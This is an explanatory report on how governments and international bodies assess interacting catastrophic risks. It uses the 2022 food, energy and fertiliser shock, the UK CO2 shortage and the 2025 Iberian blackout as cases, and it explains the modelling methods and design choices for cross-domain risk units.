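# Government and international units that assess interacting catastrophic risks

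## Why interacting risks fall between government departments

Most governments assess danger by subject. The health ministry assesses epidemics, the energy ministry assesses fuel shortages, and the finance ministry and central bank watch for debt or banking crises. Severe crises often spread from one field to another, so several governments and international bodies have set up cross-domain units, which are standing bodies that assess risks no single ministry or agency covers alone. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations all have some version of one, and financial regulators have built their own. These units vary widely in what they may see, what they may publish and whether anyone has to act on their findings. The spread of artificial intelligence affects jobs, electricity demand and military planning at the same time,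 which raises the question of whether such a unit could assess it too.

### The food, energy and finance shock of 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two countries together provided around 30% of the world's wheat and barley, a fifth of its maize and more than half of its sunflower oil. Those shares come from *Global Impact of war in Ukraine on food, energy and finance systems* (2022), a brief from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Russia was also the largest exporter of natural gas and the second-largest of oil, and together with Belarus it exported about a fifth of the world's fertiliser. By early April, food prices were 34% higher than a year earlier, crude oil prices had risen by around 60%, and gas and fertiliser prices had more than doubled.

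These price rises fed each other. In June, the UN Global Crisis Response Group described the loop in *Global impact of the war in Ukraine* (2022), though it said the loop was only beginning, so the later steps were partly a forecast. Dearer gas and diesel raise the cost of fertiliser and transport. Farmers get lower yields, and food prices rise again the next season. Dearer food adds to inflation and so to the pressure for higher interest rates. Poorer countries' currencies lose value, so their next shipment of fuel and grain costs still more. The Group counted 94 countries, home to about 1.6 billion people, that were severely exposed to at least one of the three pressures and could not cope with it. Three quarters of those people lived in countries severely exposed to all three. The Group concluded that "no one dimension of the crisis can be fixed in isolation".

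Inside a single country, different ministries were responsible for different parts of that loop. In Britain, one factory connected many of them. Ammonia plants make fertiliser from natural gas and sell the by-product, carbon dioxide, to slaughterhouses, brewers and food packers. In September 2021, months before the invasion, high gas prices led CF Fertilisers to close its two British plants. The company made about 60% of the country's CO2, according to the UK government's *Government secures agreement to ensure CO2 supplies* (2021), and the business department (BEIS) agreed to help with operating costs for three weeks so that the plant at Billingham could restart. The Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, then told MPs in a BEIS letter that he had exempted parts of the CO2 industry from competition law so that the companies could negotiate a longer deal. The UK government's *New agreement to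 ensure supplies of CO2* listed nuclear power and food processing among the sectors whose supplies an industry deal had secured.

Meanwhile, Defra, the environment and food department, was responsible for the farming side of the problem. In May 2022 British ammonium nitrate cost £716 a tonne, 152% more than a year earlier. The chair of the parliamentary committee for food and farming cited this figure in a letter to the environment secretary, quoted in Fruitnet's *Efra chair Robert Goodwill writes to George Eustice*. That August, CF announced that it would halt ammonia production at Billingham too, again because of gas prices. The chair wrote another letter, this time about food production, food security and animal welfare, as the Morning Advertiser reported in *EFRA urges Gov to stop CO2 plant shutting doors* (2022).

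BEIS was responsible for the gas market, the factory and competition law, while Defra was responsible for fertiliser, farms and food supply. The Treasury managed the public finances, and the Bank of England set the interest rate, which had to respond to food and fuel prices. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, compiled a national risk assessment in those years, but it did so from risks that were each assigned to a single department.

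A similar chain of events followed in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. UNCTAD's *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions* (2026) recorded a 97% fall in daily transits through the strait, which had carried about a quarter of seaborne oil and a third of seaborne fertiliser. Between 27 February and 9 March, gas prices in Europe rose by 74% and oil prices by 27%. In November, the UN official in charge of getting fertiliser through the strait said that fertiliser prices had risen by 30% and that 45 million people might face severe food insecurity if farmers kept missing planting seasons (Gulf News, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). He was appealing for safe passage at the time, so the 45 million figure deserves some caution, but the order of events is easier to trust because gas,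 fertiliser, food and borrowing costs had moved together only four years before.

### Cascades, compound events and common causes

Risks interact when one event changes the likelihood or harm of another. They do this in three ways, and all three occurred in the shock of 2022.

A cascade is a chain in which the failure of one system causes failures in others. For example, gas became too expensive for the ammonia plant, the plant stopped, CO2 ran short, and food processors faced stoppages. A government can stop a cascade by cutting one link, such as by storing CO2 or finding another supplier.

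A compound event is two or more overlapping shocks, whether or not one caused the other. The Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine are an example, though the pandemic did not cause the war. According to the UN Global Crisis Response Group, when the war began, three workers in five earned less in real terms than before the pandemic, and 60% of the poorest countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. The rise in bread prices therefore did more damage than the same rise would have done in 2019.

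A common cause is a single condition that makes several shocks more likely at once. Grain, gas and fertiliser all came largely from the same few countries, so one war could disrupt all three markets. Stored CO2 does little to protect against this, and the remedy is to change where a country buys these goods.

Systemic risk and global catastrophic risk are larger terms, distinct from these. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, not just one of its parts. One country's default is a loss for its creditors, whereas the chain of defaults across the developing world that the Group feared in 2022 would have been systemic. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back human civilisation worldwide. Researchers sometimes define it with a numerical threshold. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets it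 at the loss of 10% or more of the global population, which today means some 800 million deaths. The food shock of 2022 came nowhere near that, but it matters to the study of global catastrophe because it shows how harm spreads from one field to another, at a scale that governments have experienced.

### What separate scores leave out

Governments usually keep a risk register, a list of risks scored on common scales, most often likelihood and impact. Suppose a register contains a gas shortage and a food shortage, each with a 5% chance over the next five years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 5% × 5% = 0.25%.

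Now suppose that a gas shortage raises the chance of a food shortage to 30%. The chance of both becomes 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5%, which is six times higher. The register stays the same if the chance of a food shortage without a gas shortage is about 3.7%, because the overall chance of a food shortage is then still 5% (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.037 ≈ 0.05). Both departments have scored their own risk correctly, but a government that treats the two risks as independent underestimates the chance of the worst outcome, both shortages at once, by a factor of six.

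How much this matters depends on the damage when both shortages happen together. Suppose either shortage alone costs £10 billion. If both together cost £20 billion, the expected loss is £1 billion whether or not the risks are linked, so separate scores give the right average. They still give the wrong size for an emergency reserve, because the link makes a £20 billion year six times as likely. If both together cost £50 billion, because the imports that would cover one shortage cannot cover two, the expected loss rises from about £1.08 billion with independent risks to £1.45 billion with linked ones. Separate scoring is most inaccurate when shocks make each other worse, as in the loop of 2022.

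A common cause can produce the same figures even if neither shortage causes the other. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of breaking out, and each shortage has a 38.5% chance if it does and a 1.3% chance if it does not. Each shortage again has about a 5% chance overall, and the chance of both is again about 1.5%. Someone who knew only the joint probability could not tell whether to build storage or change suppliers, so an assessment also needs to identify the mechanism.

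The weak point in this calculation is the 30% chance that a food shortage follows a gas shortage. There is no long record of gas shortages to estimate it from, so experts have to judge it, using methods that have problems of their own. If the true figure is 10%, the chance of both shortages is only 0.5%. But leaving the link out of a register does not avoid the judgement, because anyone who then treats the two risks as separate is in effect assuming the figure is 5%.

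### Why departments do not correct this themselves

Parliaments organise both funding and scrutiny by sector. They vote money to a ministry for that ministry's purposes, and a committee of MPs then questions its minister about the spending. When Kwarteng reported on the CO2 deal, he copied his letter to the environment committee, the Treasury committee, the public accounts committee and the head of the national audit body, and he promised that the cost would appear in BEIS's accounts. BEIS was therefore accountable for the cost, but no one's accounts included the lost food production that the deal prevented.

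That asymmetry works against prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs an energy ministry £10 million and saves the energy sector £6 million in expected losses and the food sector £20 million. The country would gain £16 million overall. But even a careful energy minister who looks only at the energy budget will turn it down, and the food minister, who would gain most from it, has no authority over gas.

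Expertise is also divided by sector. The Cambridge risk researchers Recchia and Belfield argue that states built their institutions around older threats such as invasion, crime and terrorism, and that risks from technology, biology and the environment do not fit the resulting departments. They also say that officials lack the incentives and skills to manage extreme risks, and that much of the technical knowledge lies outside government. They add that many of these risks may take decades to arrive, while governments must pay for preparation now and the benefits go to the whole world, so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

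People who want to assess risks beyond their own department or firm may not be allowed to get the information they need. Firms in the CO2 trade could not freely discuss their supply problem until a minister lifted competition rules. In the summer of 2022 the food and farming committee asked Defra what assurances it had received about CO2 and fertiliser supply and what it had done to verify them, according to Farmers Weekly's *Efra calls on Eustice to address fertiliser market issues*. A ministry that does not regulate a factory may have little evidence beyond the owner's assurances. Official secrecy is another barrier. An intelligence service may think a war is likely, but a food analyst without security clearance cannot include that judgement in a forecast of fertiliser prices.

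Governments usually try to solve this by making one lead department responsible for assessing and planning for each risk, but that department has no control over the others. The Department of Health and Social Care led on pandemics in England, although a pandemic also closes schools and strains public finances. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole system because, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024), a single department has limited ability to coordinate or direct policy across government. Lead departments have survived in some form, and the UK government was still writing guidance for them in 2025.

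Specialists in catastrophic risk have much the same habit. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), a report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), Rumtin Sepasspour criticizes policy for often addressing one such risk at a time. He recommends planning for them together because different catastrophes often call for similar responses. That would save effort, but a shared plan for two disasters doesn't establish how much one makes the other more likely.

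### The case for leaving assessment with the specialists

Many officials would say that the departments manage well enough. A ministerial reply about Billingham, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *CF Industries*, described British food supply as highly resilient and said Defra already worked with industry and across government to monitor risks. The events of 2021 partly support this view. BEIS found the problem, paid for a restart and had an industry agreement within weeks, with no new central body. Its officials knew the company and the gas market, while a generalist in the Cabinet Office would have had to ask them about both.

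A central unit also has drawbacks. It asks busy specialists for reports, and it may repeat their analysis less well or weaken sharp warnings by averaging them with others. Rhodes and Kemp similarly argue that as international bodies multiply, so do transaction costs, contradictory rules and duplicated effort, and poorer states struggle to attend all the meetings. They still see a gap, however, because no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them.

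The arithmetic above suggests that the specialists' argument holds for each risk separately but not for the link between them. A gas expert is the right person to estimate the 5% for gas, and a food expert the 5% for food, but neither can estimate the 30% alone, and neither has a duty to. A unit would probably waste everyone's time by re-estimating the departments' own figures, but it would do work they leave undone if it brought the two experts together and made someone answerable for the link between their risks. The speed of the 2021 rescue is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that BEIS could respond to a cascade once the plant had shut, but not whether anyone had assessed the chain beforehand.

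### Five design choices

Whether a unit can do that work depends on how its founders set it up. Five choices matter most, and some of them conflict.

Location is where the unit sits, whether in a prime minister's office, an ordinary ministry, a regulator, or a research institute outside government. A unit near the head of government can more easily get other departments to cooperate, but it is also close to the day's emergencies, which tend to crowd out work on slower-moving problems.

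A unit's mandate is the task that a law or political instruction gives it. The mandate determines which risks the unit covers, how many years ahead it looks, and whether it must assess the links between risks or only list them. A unit with a statutory duty is harder to close than one that exists only because a minister wants it.

Access to information covers secret intelligence, commercial data and the departments' own unpublished estimates. Having the power to demand these is very different from being allowed to ask for them. In the CO2 case, a unit without that power would have received the same assurances from the company as Defra did.

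A unit is independent if it can choose its topics, reach unwelcome conclusions and publish them. Its independence depends on who appoints its head, who funds it and who can edit its reports before release. Independence often conflicts with access, because departments are more willing to share their worst fears with colleagues who will keep them private.

An assessment is linked to decisions when someone is obliged to respond to it. The link is weakest when a unit only circulates a report. Under stronger arrangements, a minister must reply publicly by a set date, the findings are tied to budgets or emergency plans, or the unit can issue warnings and recommendations that recipients must either follow or explain why they did not.

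## How interacting shocks are modelled

A cross-domain unit with a clear mandate and full access to information would still need a way to estimate the links between risks. Analysts have about seven methods, from a day of structured conversation to computer simulations that track every household or bank separately. The numerical methods give more precise answers, but almost all of them need a figure for how strongly one system depends on another, which analysts often have to guess.

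### Scenario workshops

For a scenario workshop, the organisers write a story about a crisis and invite the people who would have to deal with it. A workshop on Britain's 2021 carbon dioxide shortage might include energy and food officials, a fertiliser maker, a slaughterhouse manager and a supermarket buyer. The organisers reveal the story in stages. At each stage, the participants explain what they would do next, what they would need from each other and how long they could last without it. Someone records each dependency, and the workshop produces a list of knock-on effects and gaps in existing plans.

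Workshops cost little to run, and they can reveal links that no official has thought to list, because participants such as a slaughterhouse manager know how many days of CO2 their site keeps. They are much less useful for judging likelihood. Participants follow one path through one story, and a detailed story tends to seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. The results also depend on who attends. Without anyone from the CO2 trade, a workshop might have missed the most important link of 2021.

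Pant, Russell and colleagues (2020) reported in *Resilience study research for NIC* that British infrastructure sectors mainly shared narratives and expert opinions about the links between them. The researchers knew of no case in which sectors had exchanged data on individual assets, such as substations or phone exchanges, and used it in their planning.

### Cross-impact and hazard-interaction matrices

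A cross-impact matrix is a table in which experts judge how each event affects each of the others. Analysts list the same events down the side and along the top, and the experts fill each cell with a score or a conditional probability. The sum of an event's row measures how much it drives the others, and the sum of its column measures how exposed it is to them. A hazard-interaction matrix has the same layout but usually covers natural hazards, and each cell records the kind of link, such as whether an earthquake triggers a landslide or only makes one more likely. Analysts can fill in many of these cells from physical science, which they can rarely do for wars and debt crises.

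The work grows quickly. Ten events need 90 judgements and fifty events need 2,450, which at five minutes each would take about 200 hours.

Conditional probabilities let analysts check whether experts' estimates are consistent. In the earlier example, gas and food shortages were equally likely, and a gas shortage raised the chance of a food shortage to 30%. The cell for a gas shortage given a food shortage must therefore also be 30%. If a food expert has entered 10% there, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the analysts can send them back to the experts. Two experts' estimates can also be consistent and both be wrong, which this check would not detect.

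Each cell in a matrix covers one pair of shocks, so the matrix cannot represent combinations of three. A country might cope with any two of a port strike, a bad harvest and a fuel shortage, but not all three.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, produces the best-known diagrams of linked risks from surveys. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) lists several faults in them, some of which the Forum admits. The lines on the diagrams show which risks people expect to appear together, not which risks cause others. The diagrams also leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely, and they don't show the order of events over time. The survey drew on leaders and experts in the business community, and scientists who rated the same risks generally judged them more likely and more harmful.

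### Causal-loop maps

The usual alternative is to draw the causes in a causal-loop map, where each arrow carries a plus sign if the two things rise and fall together and a minus sign if one falls when the other rises. Analysts list the variables, agree on the arrows with experts in each field, and then look for closed loops. A loop amplifies a change if it has an even number of minus signs and dampens it if the number is odd.

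The food and energy loop of 2022 has one plus sign, from fuel prices to fertiliser prices, and four minus signs: from fertiliser prices to harvests, harvests to food prices, food prices to an importing country's currency, and the currency back to the local price of fuel. The loop reinforces itself because it has an even number of minus signs.

Lawrence and five co-authors have developed a detailed account of how crises become entangled. He and two of the others work at the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in Canada. The account starts with a single system, such as world finance. Slow stresses build up over years or decades and weaken whatever normally keeps the system stable. A fast trigger event, lasting days or months, then pushes it out of balance. The researchers picture a ball in a bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a smaller knock will send the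 ball over the rim. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses included opaque securities built on overpriced housing and the growing ties between large banks, and the trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

Several systems can fail together in three ways. A common stress may weaken all of them, as an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. A crisis in one system may set off or worsen a crisis in another. Lawrence and colleagues call this a domino effect, and it is a cascade in the sense used for the CO2 shortage. Two crises may also keep worsening each other in a feedback loop. Lawrence and colleagues add common triggers, where one event hits several systems at once, and give the invasion of Ukraine as an example.

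Separating stresses from triggers improves on the idea of a common cause. The invasion was a trigger that few governments could have prevented. The concentration of grain, gas and fertiliser exports in the same few countries was a stress, and importing countries had years to reduce it. A unit that maps only triggers will mostly list events outside its government's control.

*Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) turned the framework into definitions for governments and firms. The National Infrastructure Commission, then the UK government's adviser on long-term infrastructure, commissioned researchers to make similar maps of how policies, incentives and markets affect the level of service that infrastructure provides (*Systems mapping for UK infrastructure systems decision making*).

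Causal-loop maps are useful for deciding what to measure but are a poor basis for forecasts, partly because arrows are so easy to draw. One loop that Lawrence and colleagues draw runs from economic turmoil to mass grievances, then to populist leaders who cut their country off from world trade, and back to more turmoil. That is a plausible description of Venezuela, but the map has no numbers, so a loop that takes fifty years to do its damage looks the same as one that takes five months, and readers can't tell whether a damping loop is stronger. People mapping a crisis also tend to think of reinforcing loops first.

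### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. For each event, analysts fill in a table with its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Software then calculates the chance of any combination of events. When analysts learn that one event has happened, the software can also update the probabilities of the others, including those of its causes.

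In the earlier example, a possible war would make gas and food shortages more likely, though neither shortage causes the other. If an analyst learns that gas has run short, the chance of war rises from 10% to about 77%, and the chance of a food shortage rises from 5% to about 30%. A network in which the gas shortage directly causes the food shortage gives the same 30%.

The two networks lead to very different advice, however. If the gas shortage is the cause, a government that prevents it by storing gas cuts the chance of a food shortage from 5% to 3.7%, but if the war is the cause, storing gas leaves that chance at 5%. This is the first method covered so far that can quantify the effect of a safeguard, and the result depends on the analysts having drawn the right arrows.

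The tables also double in size with each yes-or-no cause added. An event with three such causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of them for combinations that no one has ever seen. The arrows in a Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent the fuel and food spiral of 2022. Analysts can work around this by copying every event for each month and drawing the arrows from one month to the next, but they then need many more numbers.

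### The inoperability input-output model

The inoperability input-output model can handle loops. Inoperability is the share of its normal function that a sector has lost, from 0 (working as planned) to 1 (stopped). Haimes and Jiang introduced the model in 2001 in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapting the tables that the economist Wassily Leontief devised to trace what each industry buys from the others. They treated the linear version as a first approximation to a more general model of risk.

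The whole model is one equation:

q = Aq + c

Here q is the list of each sector's total loss, c is the list of direct shocks, and A is a table of how much of one sector's loss passes to another. For an invented country with three sectors, the equation might look like this:

- power loss = 0.2 × telecoms loss + direct shock to power
- telecoms loss = 0.5 × power loss + direct shock to telecoms
- payments loss = 0.3 × power loss + 0.6 × telecoms loss + direct shock to payments

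Suppose a storm knocks out 20% of power. Telecoms lose half of that, 10%. Power stations and grid operators need telecoms, so power loses another 2%, telecoms lose another 1%, and so on in ever smaller rounds until power has lost 22.2% and telecoms 11.1%. Payments lose 0.3 × 22.2% + 0.6 × 11.1% = 13.3%. Counting only the direct effect of the initial power loss on payments would give 6%.

The table gives the result for the storm, for a separate direct shock to telecoms, and for both together.

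| Direct shock | Power loses | Telecoms lose | Payments lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of power | 22.2% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| 10% of telecoms | 2.2% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| Both | 24.4% | 22.2% | 20.7% |

The bottom row is the sum of the two above it (13.3% and 7.3% add to 20.7% when unrounded). This holds for any values in A, because the equation is linear. The model can therefore follow a cascade through any number of rounds, but it can't show two shocks doing more damage together than the sum of what each does alone, which is the case where separate risk scores are most misleading.

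The modeller can fix this by adding a threshold, for example by assuming that the payment system shuts down once it has lost more than 20% of its function, because banks can no longer settle with each other. The storm or the telecoms failure alone leaves payments running at a reduced level. Together they cause a 20.7% loss, which is enough to shut the system down.

This result depends heavily on one estimate in the table. If telecoms depend on power by 0.4 instead of 0.5, the joint shock reduces payments by 18.9% and the system keeps working. Two engineers could disagree by that much and reach opposite conclusions about whether people could still buy groceries.

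Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, a paper for Norway's defence research institute, describes three sources for the numbers in A. One is a survey of physical connections, which takes enormous effort for anything but a simple system. Another is national economic statistics, which Santos and Haimes (2004), in *Modeling the Demand Reduction Input‐Output (I‐O) Inoperability Due to Terrorism*, took from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. These statistics are thorough and easy to get, but using them means assuming that sectors depend on each other physically as much as they trade. That assumption fails for a hospital, which spends little on water but cannot do without it. Large disruptions also change the structure of the economy that the statistics describe, so modellers who use them often limit the direct shock to 10%. Sellevåg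 notes that a large power cut then falls outside the model.

The third source is experts, who choose from a scale on which "some degradation" of a sector counts as 0.02 and a "complete stop" as 0.5. In the version built on physical connections, a failure that is certain to stop another sector counts as 1, so the same fact can be entered as 0.5 or 1 depending on who fills in the table. Sellevåg reports that infrastructure operators can judge fairly well how an outage elsewhere would affect their own service, but find it hard to say how their own failure would affect others. A unit that wants to know how a gas shortage affects food should therefore ask the food industry first.

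Sellevåg also ran a version of the model that includes time, on an invented case with 13 sectors. After a twelve-hour outage in one sector, losses in the others peaked about 40 to 80 hours after the outage began. The lag depends on the recovery rates he chose, but it suggests that crisis managers may need to keep responding after the original outage ends.

### Models of real infrastructure networks

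Input-output models treat "power" as a single sector, although a country has thousands of substations and only some of them feed a hospital or a railway. An infrastructure network model maps each asset as a node and each cable, pipe or track as a link. Further links join the networks, such as the one from a substation to the phone exchange it supplies. The modeller deletes a node, then keeps deleting any others that have lost their last route to a supply until no more fail. The output is a list of failures and the number of people cut off.

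Pant and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a model of Great Britain's electricity, telecoms, railway and major road networks, and of water networks in England and Wales. The National Infrastructure Commission paid for the model as a pilot. The team simulated the failure of each electricity and telecoms node in turn and traced its effects through the other networks.

Pant and colleagues found that when each asset drew its supply from only one place, about 40% of electricity failures went on to disrupt telecoms and at least one of rail and water. A further 20% fed back and caused more electricity failures. When each asset had two sources, the 40% fell to 5.6%, and a third source made little further difference. In tests on the 50 worst failures, backup batteries and generators kept the disruption from growing for about ten hours, after which it grew quickly.

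These results would help a government decide whether to pay for second connections or bigger batteries, but nobody had a map of the links between the networks. No rule obliges British operators to share data on their links to other networks, and many do not have it. The team therefore mostly joined each asset to the nearest suitable one, for example a water works to the closest low-voltage substation and a substation to the closest phone exchange. That produced 103,624 links in the single-supply version. Choosing the nearest asset is a sensible guess because engineers often build the shortest connection, but Pant and colleagues say some assets were very likely connected in the wrong place. They had no data on how electricity and water depend on telecoms.

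According to the study, the lack of data also makes it hard to estimate how many spare connections the real networks have. This matters more than a few misplaced cables, because the 40% and 5.6% figures come from different assumptions about those spare connections. The study gives good grounds for thinking that adding spare connections where they are missing would help a lot, but it can't establish how many are missing.

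The worst single failure in the model cut off about 8 million users in a day, mainly through the water supply. That is probably because one node, with about that many customers attached, represents all water demand in the London region, and it switched off completely. Real water companies can lose supply to only part of a city. Pant and colleagues counted a utility asset as failed only if it lost all service, because they wanted worst cases. They also tested only failures that begin at a single point, whereas a flood or a storm would hit many points at once.

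In November 2025, the *NIRD CoE* project page from DAFNI, a British computing platform for infrastructure research, still described the lack of coherent data on interconnected networks as a problem for government agencies. Pant leads the project, which is meant to deliver open-source software for testing linked networks against extreme weather. Financial regulators can get data more easily because they can order banks to supply the figures for stress tests.

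### Agent-based models

All of these models leave out changes in people's behaviour. For example, motorists who hear of a fuel shortage fill their tanks, which makes the shortage worse. An agent-based model simulates many people or firms individually. The modeller writes rules for how each kind of agent behaves, sets the starting conditions and decides which agents can see or trade with each other. The computer then simulates their actions step by step, and the modeller repeats the run many times with different random draws. The runs produce a range of outcomes, from which the modeller can calculate, for example, the share of 1,000 runs in which the filling stations run dry.

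In an example based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on crowds, 100 drivers hear a rumour. One joins the queue at once, another joins when there is 1 person in it, another when there are 2, and so on up to the last driver, who joins when there are 99. All 100 end up in the queue. But if the driver who was waiting to see 1 person waits to see 2 instead, the first driver queues alone.

The main reason for using agent-based models is that they can produce this jump from one driver at a pump to a fuel crisis, which no linear model could. The jump also shows how these models fail, because no survey of drivers could reliably distinguish the town that has a crisis from the one that doesn't. Several different sets of rules can usually reproduce the same past event but give different predictions for the next one. Sellevåg grants that agent-based and detailed network models can represent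 infrastructure quite accurately, but adds that they need a lot of computing and large amounts of data that are hard to get. A unit with a dozen staff would probably do better to borrow a model from a university than to build its own.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A real cascade is the best test of these methods, such as the one on 28 April 2025, when the power systems of Spain and Portugal collapsed just after half past twelve. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes the official investigators, who called it the most severe blackout in the European power system in over 20 years. Both countries lost their entire load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

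In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, differences in how operators regulate voltage, rapid drops in output, and generators disconnecting in Spain. Generators disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage gets too high, but here the disconnections helped push the voltage higher, which caused more generators to disconnect.

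The Iberian blackout had already raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to phase out nuclear power. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, highlighted the power system's inability to control overvoltage. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had a seat on the panel and denied any wrongdoing.

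The British network model would not have predicted the Iberian collapse. In that model, failures of the best-connected substations on the high-voltage grid did little harm, because engineers design that part of the grid to survive the loss of any one component. The most damaging failures were in local distribution. That is a fair conclusion about single failures, but the Iberian collapse happened on the high-voltage grid and had many causes at once. The model also does not represent voltage. It checks only whether a route to a power station exists, and such routes did exist in Spain.

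An input-output model would not have predicted the blackout either, because the user has to supply the direct shock. It could estimate the effects of a given blackout, although a version with the usual 10% limit on shocks could not accept this one as an input. Grid engineers already simulate voltage in detail, so a cross-domain unit does not need to repeat that work. It does need to ask them how likely a total loss of power is, rather than assume that the largest failure in its own model is the largest possible.

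Cross-domain models ought to be most useful for the later hours of an outage. Pant and colleagues assumed that a mobile phone mast has at most 2 hours of backup power, a phone exchange 24 hours and a water site 72. On those figures, a 16-hour outage would shut down the masts early and leave some water sites running until the power came back. Spain and Portugal now have the evidence to check such assumptions. The grid investigation is unlikely to supply it, because the panel came from grid operators, coordination centres and energy regulators, and ENTSO-E's *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) lists generating units, large grid users and network operators as its data sources. Other agencies would have to establish how far phone, payment and water services fell in each hour. If a cross-domain unit collected those figures after every big outage, it could slowly replace the guesses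 in table A with measurements.

### How far to trust expert probabilities

Most of the catastrophes on a national list have no outage to measure, so estimates have to rely on people's judgement. The largest test of such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate and AI. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events.

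Experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone and in groups, over four stages, and tried to persuade each other. Because no one could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction, the organisers also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to an agreed estimate.

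Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observed that experts and superforecasters did not converge in most categories of risk. After four months of paid argument, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. A government that used the experts' figures would spend quite differently from one that used the superforecasters'.

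The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-range questions that could be scored by the middle of 2025. So the experts' greater alarm did not go with less accurate forecasting, at least over three years.

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions were about language models' future scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had assigned the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and the superforecasters had assigned them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

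The three results were not independent, because faster progress in language models was a common cause of all of them. The forecasting error was therefore closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent gives a joint chance of about 1 in 43 for the experts and about 1 in 740 for the superforecasters, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. The results still count in favour of the experts on AI, but it would be rash to extend that conclusion to nuclear war.

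The entries in a cross-impact matrix are also hard to check because they are conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a food shortage if there is a gas shortage. A unit can score that forecast only if the gas shortage happens. If it collects twenty such forecasts, each conditional on a different event with a 5% chance of happening in the next five years, it can expect to check about one in that time. Its staff could get more practice by adding smaller and more frequent events, such as a week of high gas prices or a closed port, and asking the same experts how each would affect food prices a month later.

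## United Kingdom: a central assessment built from departments' risks

The United Kingdom's cross-domain unit, part of the Cabinet Office, runs the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the country's most serious acute risks, which are sudden events limited in time, such as floods, epidemics and attacks. The government also publishes a version for emergency planners and businesses, the National Risk Register. The newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

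The Cabinet Office sets the method, but other departments own, describe and score the risks. This division of work largely determines how the NSRA handles links between risks. The entry for a failure of the whole national electricity grid, like the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025, is a good example because almost every other service needs power.

### How a grid failure becomes a scenario

Departments keep their own long risk registers, and only the most serious risks go into the NSRA. According to an older method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, to qualify, a scenario had to count as a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or seriously threaten national security, and it had to have a credible possibility of happening within two years. Officials also consult the devolved governments, government scientists, universities and industry, according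 to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

Officials deliberately leave the list incomplete. They choose scenarios that represent the wider range of dangers, so that a plan for a common consequence, such as mass casualties or a loss of running water, also works for an emergency that isn't on the list.

A grid failure easily passes the tests. It could severely disrupt all other critical systems, according to the Cabinet Office's 2023 register entry, *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*. Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, but Argentina and Uruguay did in 2019.

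The lead department, here the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to a summary in the trade magazine Professional Security, in the 2023 version telecoms, water, sewage, fuel and gas supplies fail after the power does, and restoring electricity takes up to seven days.

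The NSRA assesses cascades, but it records each one in the entry for the event that starts it. The energy department has to describe how a blackout would affect water and phone services, a kind of judgement that Sellevåg reported infrastructure operators find hard. A good energy entry therefore depends on checks by the water and telecoms departments.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

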